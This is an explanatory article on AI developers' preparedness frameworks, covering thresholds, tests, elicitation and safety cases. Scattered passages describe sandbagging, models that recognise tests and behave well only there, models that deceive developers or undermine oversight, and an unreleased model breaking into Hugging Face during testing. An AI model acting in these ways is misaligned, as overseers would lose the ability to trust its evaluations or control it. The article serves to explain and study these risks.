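# Preparedness frameworks and the evaluations behind them: setting thresholds, testing models and checking the results

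## What a preparedness framework is and how its parts connect

A preparedness framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, what level of each ability requires stronger protection, and who decides how to respond when a model reaches that level. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies publish their policies and train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day.

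Preparedness frameworks deal with very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. The companies handle smaller harms, such as a chatbot helping someone write fraudulent emails, under other rules.

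### One imagined model, start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to train a model called Heron. (Heron and all its numbers are invented.) Before training, the developer starts by writing a *threat model*, which describes how a model's ability could lead to severe harm and names the actor, the steps and the harm. In Heron's threat model, the actors are a small gang of extortionists who can program but have never broken into an industrial network. With a model's help, they get into the control systems of a country's water utilities, spread from machine to machine, lock out the engineers and shut down the pumps until they are paid a ransom.

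OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria, which exclude many bad outcomes. The ability must have a plausible causal path to harm, it must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because of the measurement criterion, an ability that could kill thousands stays off the main list if nobody yet knows how to test it rigorously. OpenAI can at most put it among its "Research Categories" until such tests exist.

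The developer uses the threat model to set a *capability threshold*, a written description of the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For Heron, the threshold is that the model can guide a competent programmer with no hacking experience through a complete attack on a well-defended industrial network. A model can't be scored automatically against a description like this, so the developer needs tests.

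The testers cannot try Heron on a real water utility, so they build a practice network of thirty machines, with no defenders watching, and instruct Heron to take it over. This is a *proxy test*. It measures something easier to measure than the dangerous ability, and the testers use the result to estimate that ability. Before the first run, they also set an *indicative threshold* of three successes in ten runs. They will treat a score that high as a sign that Heron may have reached the capability threshold.

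Heron first scores zero out of ten, but they learn little from this because they gave the model only a bare command line and one short attempt at each run. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through tools, prompting, more computing power or extra training. After a week of it, Heron scores two out of ten. Anthropic reviewed the first year of its own policy in October 2024 and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, as recorded on its public page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

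The testers take two more measurements. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The developer has forty programmers try to break into the practice network, twenty using Heron and twenty using a search engine and ordinary hacking software. Eight of the programmers using Heron get in, compared with three of the others. *Time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Heron's time horizon is six hours, while the attack in the threat model would take a skilled team several weeks.

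The developer now has to make a *determination*, its formal judgement on whether Heron has reached the capability threshold. The most convenient option would be a *rule-out argument*, which uses test results to argue that a model has not reached the threshold. In this case, the argument would be that Heron mostly fails on thirty undefended machines, so it would fail on a real network with people defending it. But a second week of elicitation might have taken Heron from two successes to five. If the developer does not trust the rule-out argument, it can make a *precautionary designation* and treat Heron as over the threshold because the evidence cannot rule that out.

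In August 2026 OpenAI was in roughly this position with a model called Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber ability it defines. It called this assessment preliminary and paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

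A determination can concern models that are not yet finished. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI progress, based on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged, with some stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both conclusions can be true.

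Heron's developer makes the precautionary designation, so it must now put *safeguards* in place, which are any measures that lower the risk from a capable model. It trains Heron to refuse requests for attacks, monitors how customers use it, limits access, and secures the weights, the file of numbers that a thief could run without any of the other protections. Then it writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

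The people named in the framework then decide whether to release Heron, release it to a few customers, or hold it back. If a competitor already sells a model as capable as Heron, someone will argue that Heron's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what other developers' models already create, is small. Every developer can make that argument about the others, so the total risk can rise while each company truthfully reports that it added little. At Anthropic, when such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the management, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

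Finally, Heron's developer publishes a report of its results, reasoning and determination, with some passages blacked out. Ideally, an *external reviewer*, a person or body outside the developer, examines the tests, the reasoning or the company's conduct. Anthropic calls its version of the report a Risk Report and has committed to publishing one every three to six months.

A real model goes through much of this more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, use by outsiders), and a model needs a safety review to advance to the next. A mistake early in the chain also carries through to the end. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. According to chief scientist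 Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### Ability, tendency and risk

Heron's tests all measured ability, which is what the model can do when skilled people try hard to get results from it. A tendency (researchers usually write "propensity") is what the model does or attempts in use. Risk is the chance and size of the harm, given who can reach the model, what they want and what stands in their way. Heron has the same ability on a computer with no network connection as it does on sale to the public, but it poses a tiny fraction of the risk.

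How much a model's tendencies matter depends on the threat model. In the water-utility story, the gang intends the harm and Heron only has to comply. A tendency to refuse helps only as long as the gang can't talk Heron out of it, or steal the weights and train it away. So it makes sense to define misuse thresholds by ability and count refusals later, among the safeguards. In other threat models, the model itself deceives its developer or sabotages its work, which the field calls misalignment. That harm requires both the ability and the tendency, so a developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks one or the other.

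OpenAI's wording roughly follows this distinction. It describes long-range autonomy, acting over a long series of steps without human direction, as an ability. It uses "ability and propensity" for undermining safeguards and for sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than under real conditions. Sandbagging is a particular problem because it makes the tests unreliable, and every later step in the chain above depends on them. OpenAI tries to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else assumes a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

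Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues these matters separately. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims. The first, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three are about tendencies, and one of them is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Two more concern the chance that safeguards would stop what remains, one concerns the adequacy of the threat models themselves, and the eighth covers misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Anthropic gives an overall assessment of risk only later. The limitations it lists include that the models might have stronger covert abilities, or recognize tests more often, than it believes. The second limitation is mainly a problem for claims about tendencies, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test.

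When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Past the threshold, the developer has to base the case for safety on safeguards and the model's tendencies, and good evidence about those is harder to get.

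### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a preparedness framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and that Anthropic undertook to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

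OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a "living document" on how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later.

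By December 2025, twelve companies had published a preparedness framework. METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine common elements, only three of which appear in all twelve frameworks. Every company commits to safeguards on the models it deploys, to some form of accountability, and to updating the policy. All but the Korean company Naver promise to protect model weights. Nine state capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and nine say when or how often they will test. Eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to eliciting a model's full ability.

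That last count is the most worrying, because a company that makes little effort to draw out an ability is likely to miss it, and a missed ability can't trigger a threshold. METR's counts also cover what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. One entry is out of date because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, though it remains free to pause in others.

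GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

### The versions in force

OpenAI's practices seem to have moved ahead of its written framework, which is still version 2, of 15 April 2025. Most of that text dates from December 2023, and Constantin reports that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, and six weeks later it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. Its November account of those practices includes safety cases and reviews at every stage, and the same advisory group and board committee as version 2.

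Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the fourth revision since the February rewrite. The company is considering another update, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story from November. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework on 22 September 2025, and the company added version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. As of 4 December 2026, no newer version of any of the three appears to be public.

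| Framework | Harms covered | Names of the levels | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership approves or rejects; a board committee oversees |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Capability thresholds without numbers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also Board and Trust where marginal risk is a major reason |
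| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Tracked Capability Levels, Critical Capability Levels | Safety case review before launch; deciding body not named in the announcement |

The harms in Google DeepMind's row follow METR's listing for version 3.0. The April announcement introduced new levels but mentioned no new harms. Cyberattack is missing from Anthropic's row because its current policy has no threshold for it, although METR still listed cyber operations among the harms that version 2.2 covered.

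Some of the terms are easy to confuse. OpenAI uses "Critical" for the higher of its two levels. Google DeepMind uses it for the basic threshold for severe harm, and added the tracked levels to spot less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic originally used "ASL" to describe both models and safeguards, but now uses it for the protections it maintains on existing models. Some press accounts, including Help Net Security's of August 2026, list persuasion among OpenAI's categories, but version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not include it. OpenAI covers harmful manipulation in a separate, similarly titled document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to address specific regulatory obligations.

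## Writing a capability threshold

A developer turns a threat model into a capability threshold by writing a sentence that people can later judge true or false of a particular model. The developer has to specify the *actor* (who would do the harm, with what skills and money), the *task* the actor must complete, the *baseline* (what the actor could do without the model), the *degree of help* the model must add, and the *harm* that follows if the actor succeeds.

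The threshold for Heron, the invented model from the walkthrough above, was that it can guide a competent programmer with no hacking experience through a complete attack on a well-defended industrial network. The actor and the task are clear enough, and "guide through" is the degree of help. The harm, a country without running water, comes from the threat model. But the threshold has no baseline, so Heron could cross it by repeating a manual that the programmer could have downloaded for free. The developer can fix this by adding that the programmer would have failed with only the tools available in 2021.

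### Four published thresholds, part by part

All three companies have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, groups these weapons with radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Baseline | Degree of help | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to do it | Terror attacks with known agents |
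| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | None stated | "Significantly help" | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Design a new agent and deploy it, start to finish | The best AI models of 2023 | Stands in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
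| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | An attack in one of Google's "reference scenarios" | No generative AI | Enough to add expected harm | "Severe scale", with no figure |

The novices in OpenAI's threshold and the science graduates in Anthropic's are nearly the same group, but the tasks differ. OpenAI's wording includes only creating the threat, while Anthropic's includes creating and deploying it. A model that could talk a biology graduate through growing a pathogen but couldn't help with spreading it would cross OpenAI's threshold as written, but arguably not Anthropic's. OpenAI's tests cover more than its wording, with five stages from the first idea to the release. The degree of help differs too. Under OpenAI's threshold, novices must become able to do something they otherwise couldn't. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" could also cover slightly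 raising a very small chance of success.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most exact of the four, largely because of its footnotes, where the company specifies the team's budget, the number of specialists and the comparison with COVID-19. The company adds there that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual attackers.

Some thresholds involve no human actor. OpenAI's High level covers abilities that make an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, while its Critical level covers those that open a new route with no ready precedent. A model can reach Critical in biology by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention. In the second case the model is not helping anyone, so the threshold needs no baseline or degree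 of help, and testers only have to find out whether the model can do the work.

### What the choice of baseline changes

The choice of baseline alone can determine the result. In an invented example, testers give novices a laboratory planning task, and 4% succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with the best AI models of 2023, 24% with the models competitors sell today, and 28% with the new model. The success rate with the new model is seven times the 2021 rate, nearly three times the 2023 rate, and one-sixth higher than the rate with competitors' current models.

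A baseline that moved with the market would be the most lenient. A series of models, each a little better than the last, could take novices from 4% to 90% without any one of them adding much. OpenAI's fixed date prevents this, but it makes the comparison harder to run as the years pass. By 2026 a tester must keep AI-written answers out of the control group's search results, and can't remove what participants have already learned from chatbots.

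Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a 2023 baseline, which excludes whatever help GPT-4 and its contemporaries already gave. Those models probably gave a team of PhDs little help, so excluding it weakens the threshold less than it would for novices. Anthropic specifies no baseline for its other threshold, so evaluators have to pick one before "significantly help" has a definite meaning.

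Google excludes generative AI from the baseline but doesn't fix it to a date, so better databases or cheaper laboratory equipment can raise the baseline over time, but other companies' chatbots can't. Google considers competitors' models later, when it judges how much risk a release would add. This seems better because the company can first acknowledge that a model is dangerous and then argue about marginal risk where others can see the argument.

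### Which harms get a threshold

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether to track an ability, and therefore whether to write a threshold for it. The risk must be *plausible*, *measurable*, *severe*, *net new*, and *instantaneous or irremediable*. OpenAI counts an old kind of harm as "net new" if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a new actor.

Version 2 took several risks off the tracked list, including persuasion and nuclear weapons. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but it did not name the ones persuasion failed.

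Persuasion easily meets the first criterion and partly meets the second. Researchers can measure changes of opinion by asking people before and after, but such a result is far from predicting thousands of deaths. Severity is the hardest criterion to meet, because a stolen election can be a disaster without killing anyone or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars. Propaganda is old, but the scale and low cost of personalized propaganda for millions of people at once could make it count as net new. Persuasion may also fail the last criterion, because manipulation usually works slowly and leaves time to respond.

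Google, by contrast, later added a threshold for harmful manipulation. This critical level, which Google labels exploratory, covers a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google accepts that such harm comes more slowly and that society can defend itself, and on those grounds argues against very costly security for the model's weights. Under OpenAI's criteria, slowness is a reason to leave the risk out of the framework.

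Nuclear harm would clearly be severe and irreversible, but the risk is hard to measure because much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified. OpenAI says it cannot study the risk fully outside a classified setting. It also says that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, weaken the causal link between a model's capabilities and the harm. The company therefore moved nuclear and radiological risk to its Research Categories, where it develops threat models and tests but has set no thresholds. It still trains models to refuse high-risk weapons questions and checks that they do.

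The measurability criterion is easy to defend, since a threshold that nobody can test gives a false sense of control. But it can exclude a large risk because testers aren't allowed to know what they would need to measure it. The tracked list is best read as the risks OpenAI thinks it can measure, which are fewer than the risks it worries about.

### Early triggers

Safeguards take months to build, so a developer needs warning before a model crosses a threshold. The three companies have tried different ways of getting that warning.

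Google uses two lower thresholds, which are easy to confuse. A *tracked capability level* corresponds to a smaller harm than a critical level. For CBRN, it means giving actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm. Google sets an *alert threshold* marginally before a critical level, to flag models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

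Google requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards for a model at a tracked level, and adds a safety case only at a critical level. Its other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to find and use details about where it is running. A model reaches this level if these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The threshold therefore sets the burden of proof, since doubt about whether the model could do this is enough to cross it, even if nobody has shown that it could.

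If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response may include moving the threshold. That is sensible when the threshold was badly placed, but it is also a weakness, because moving the threshold can be the only consequence of a model reaching it.

Anthropic's first policy had a more ambitious trigger, a sixfold safety margin in *effective compute*. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. A developer that doubles its computing power and triples its efficiency therefore has six times as much. With a sixfold margin, the tests should give a warning while a dangerous model would still need at least six times as much effective compute as the model being tested. If the company then repeats its full tests at every fourfold increase, it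 will run at least one more round before it has enough effective compute to train a dangerous model.

To establish such a margin, the company has to predict how an ability will grow. Suppose a model scores 20% on a proxy test and experts consider a score of 60% dangerous. The margin holds if six times the effective compute would raise the score to 40%, but not if it would raise it to 70%. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, were not designed to establish the margin. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough guesses. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

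The revised policy of that month dropped the number and called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results. Anthropic said it still aspired to set a precise margin. It was right not to keep a number it couldn't support, but without one, outsiders could no longer judge whether the margin was wide enough. Google's term "marginally" is also too vague for them to judge this.

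### Thresholds on ability and thresholds on risk

Most of these thresholds have so far described what a model can do. A developer could instead set a limit on estimated risk, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For novice attackers, a simple estimate multiplies the number of attempts a year by the rise in the chance of success and the deaths per success. With invented figures of ten attempts a year, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and 10,000 deaths per success, the model would add 200 expected deaths a year.

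A risk threshold is closer to what people care about. Only a risk threshold distinguishes Heron on a sealed computer from Heron on public sale. Risk estimates also allow a developer to add up several threats, account for the effect of its safeguards and compare the total with the risk society accepts from, say, a chemical plant. Most importantly, a developer that sets a risk threshold has to state how much danger it is prepared to impose on other people.

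Tests of the model mainly help estimate how much it raises the chance of success. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to commit mass murder and would try it with a chatbot. One attempt a year would give 20 expected deaths, and a hundred would give 2,000. Catastrophes are too rare for data to show which figure is right, and a company that wants to release its model will find it easy to believe the lower one. An ability threshold doesn't require an estimate of attempts. Testers can check it before release, and they can agree on whether novices completed the task even if they disagree about terrorism.

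Google describes its critical levels as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, but it words the CBRN level in terms of "additional expected harm". Two reviewers could therefore agree on everything the model did in testing but disagree on whether it had reached that level, because one expects more attackers.

A better arrangement is to use a model's ability to trigger a decision and risk to make it. OpenAI roughly does this. It chooses its categories by a broad assessment of risk, writes the thresholds as abilities, and then asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk. Anthropic combines ability thresholds with Risk Reports that it says quantify risk across its deployed models. None of the three frameworks gives a figure for how much risk its developer will accept, so the decision still depends on words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently".

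### A shared limit based on perplexity

Every threshold so far starts with a harm that somebody has imagined, so all of them can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. This weakness is one reason a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist is attractive. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

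A language model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Call the probability it gave to the token that actually came next *p*. Over a passage of *N* tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. Perplexity is *e* raised to this score. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

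OpenAI measured its models on text from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Despite this seemingly slow progress, the model at 0.76 began solving open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for over a year, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further such leaps between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and acknowledges that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If he is right, safety margins will also be less reliable, because they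 depend on abilities growing smoothly.

He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until it could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before developers build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

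Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the measure, which are quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small gains near it may bring larger leaps in intelligence. When a model learns to reason step by step, its abilities rise sharply but its perplexity does not change.

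The last of these is the most damaging for a safety limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped almost none of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. He still wants every developer to publish its scores, even if at first people can only compare models from the same company.

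The scores come from OpenAI's private code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that third parties cannot verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Nobody has decided who would check whether a developer had met the milestone.

A perplexity limit includes none of the five parts (actor, task, baseline, degree of help, and harm), so it would be a poor basis for choosing safeguards against biological weapons. It could work as an alarm. If a new model's score fell below the range seen in earlier models, its developer would widen the tests before doing anything else with it. The scores would not need to be comparable between companies for this purpose, and a false alarm would only add some testing time.

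### How thresholds go wrong

Vague wording is the most common fault. The thresholds above depend largely on words like "meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially", which a company under pressure will interpret for itself. Some vagueness becomes clear only when people try to apply a threshold. After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, readers noticed that its threshold for automated research could mean either doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress, and revised the threshold again in July.

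A threshold can also be clear but have no response attached. Google says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold before deciding on specific mitigations. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one, and its present policy mostly calls for strong arguments where earlier versions listed controls. There is a fair case for this, because lists of controls go out of date and can force a company to spend effort on the wrong ones. But Anthropic also acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's. It is a bad time to start deciding which safeguards are enough when a finished model is waiting for release, because each safeguard visibly delays it.

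Companies may also reword a threshold as their models approach it, sometimes because the old one was wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it had wanted at least some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer believed this level of ability called for the stronger safeguards. Keeping a mistaken threshold for the sake of consistency would have wasted effort, but a company that wanted to avoid an expensive obligation could give the same explanation.

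Anthropic's change to its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 raises this difficulty more sharply. Anthropic explained briefly that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". The current wording follows a specific threat model, in which the main barrier to a new weapon is a shortage of human experts, and an AI model becomes dangerous when it can replace an expert.

The objection is that substitution is a demanding test. A model might save a well-funded team months of work, catch its errors and suggest better designs, and still not replace a world-leading specialist. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for a related threat, which covered capabilities that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. The model in this example might well meet that threshold but not the present one. The company that chose the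 wording also builds the models, judges them and bears the consequences if one crosses the threshold.

Not all the changes since 2025 make the threshold more lenient. The team in the current threshold needs only millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, which is a lower bar than a state weapons programme. The footnotes also make the threshold easier to apply. So the stated reason may well be true, but an outsider can't tell from a few words in a changelog.

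Anthropic's procedure for changes helps somewhat. The Board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the differences. But it may publish as late as the day the new version takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. A developer could address most of the suspicion by judging its current models against both the old and new wording and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the rewording made a difference to those models and, if so, which safeguards depended on it.

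## Choosing tests that track the threshold

Developers rarely test whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous act, such as releasing a pathogen, because the test itself could cause harm. They use proxy tests instead, so their judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold is only as reliable as the link between the proxy and the ability that the threshold describes.

### What stands in for the act

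The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from an industry body of AI developers, describes three ways to use proxies to judge how dangerous a model is. The easiest is a *relative capability assessment*, which compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. It usually relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. If Heron scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks than a model already on sale without special safeguards, it is probably no more dangerous. The comparison can mislead when the new model has a kind of ability that the older one lacks. For example, a model that can interpret photographs of a laboratory bench might help a novice more than a more capable model that only reads text.

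A *bottleneck assessment* tests a step that experts believe stops most attackers. Suppose the gang in Heron's threat model can get into a utility's office network but can't write commands for the pump controllers. If they still can't write them with Heron's help, the attack fails, however good Heron is at everything else. One failed step is therefore enough for a rule-out argument if attackers can't get round it. The Forum warns that experts may pick the wrong step. It gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also use a second model that has the missing skill.

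In a *threat simulation assessment*, people work through a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without. The developer no longer has to guess which step matters most, but it has to recruit participants and wait for results. The Forum suggests this method for models that have got past every bottleneck the experts can identify.

Many common benchmarks are much further from the harm. The Forum's examples include WMDP, a set of questions on knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Another is SWE-bench, which has a model repair faults in real software and is used as a sign of how well it can work on its own. A model could do well on both and still be unable to carry out an attack.

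### Automated evaluations and deep dives

*Scalable evaluations*, one of the two kinds OpenAI uses, are automated proxy tests, each with an indicative threshold. Every model the framework covers goes through them before release. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

*Deep dives* help check whether the automated results are right. They include red-teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model), consultations with specialists, and studies by outside organisations, some in biological laboratories. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous but less frequent.

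A team should set the indicative threshold before seeing any results, because once it has seen a score of 62% it can easily persuade itself that the danger starts at 70%. Crossing the indicative threshold doesn't prove that the model has crossed the capability threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect their interpretation. It can then decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or call for a deep dive first.

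This arrangement catches false alarms better than missed dangers. A score above the indicative threshold gives the group a reason to look harder, but after a score below it, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. If the automated test was wrong, the error may go unnoticed until one of the "periodic" deep dives that OpenAI uses to validate its automated tests. A developer should therefore run some deep dives on models with low automated scores.

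### From a score to an ability

A test is *valid* for a capability threshold if a high score means the ability is present and a low score means it is absent. Few tests meet both conditions well. A model may score high without the ability because the answers were in its training data or because the grading has a loophole. It may score low despite having the ability because it refuses to answer, misreads the format, or gives a correct answer that the grader marks wrong.

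OpenAI says it wants tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that really are dangerous. A test can have good recall and poor precision, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and that one model in ten is dangerous. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

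| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe models | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |
| Share that is dangerous | 33% | 1.4% | 10% |

Most of the flagged models are safe because there are so many more safe models to begin with. With *p* for the share of models that are dangerous, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of safe models that the test wrongly flags, the two results are

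$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{cleared}) = \frac{(1-r)p}{(1-r)p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

In this example, a flag raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 33%, which justifies closer investigation but is a weak basis for concluding that the model has crossed the threshold. If the test raises no flag, the chance falls from 10% to about 1.4%.

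Easy proxy tests tend to be better at ruling an ability out than at ruling it in. A model that can't answer textbook questions about virology almost certainly can't talk a novice through growing a virus, but one that can answer them may still be useless when the novice's cells keep dying for no obvious reason. Hard, realistic tests are better at ruling an ability in. If Heron takes over a well-defended practice network, it clearly has a dangerous ability, but if it fails, it may have missed only one step.

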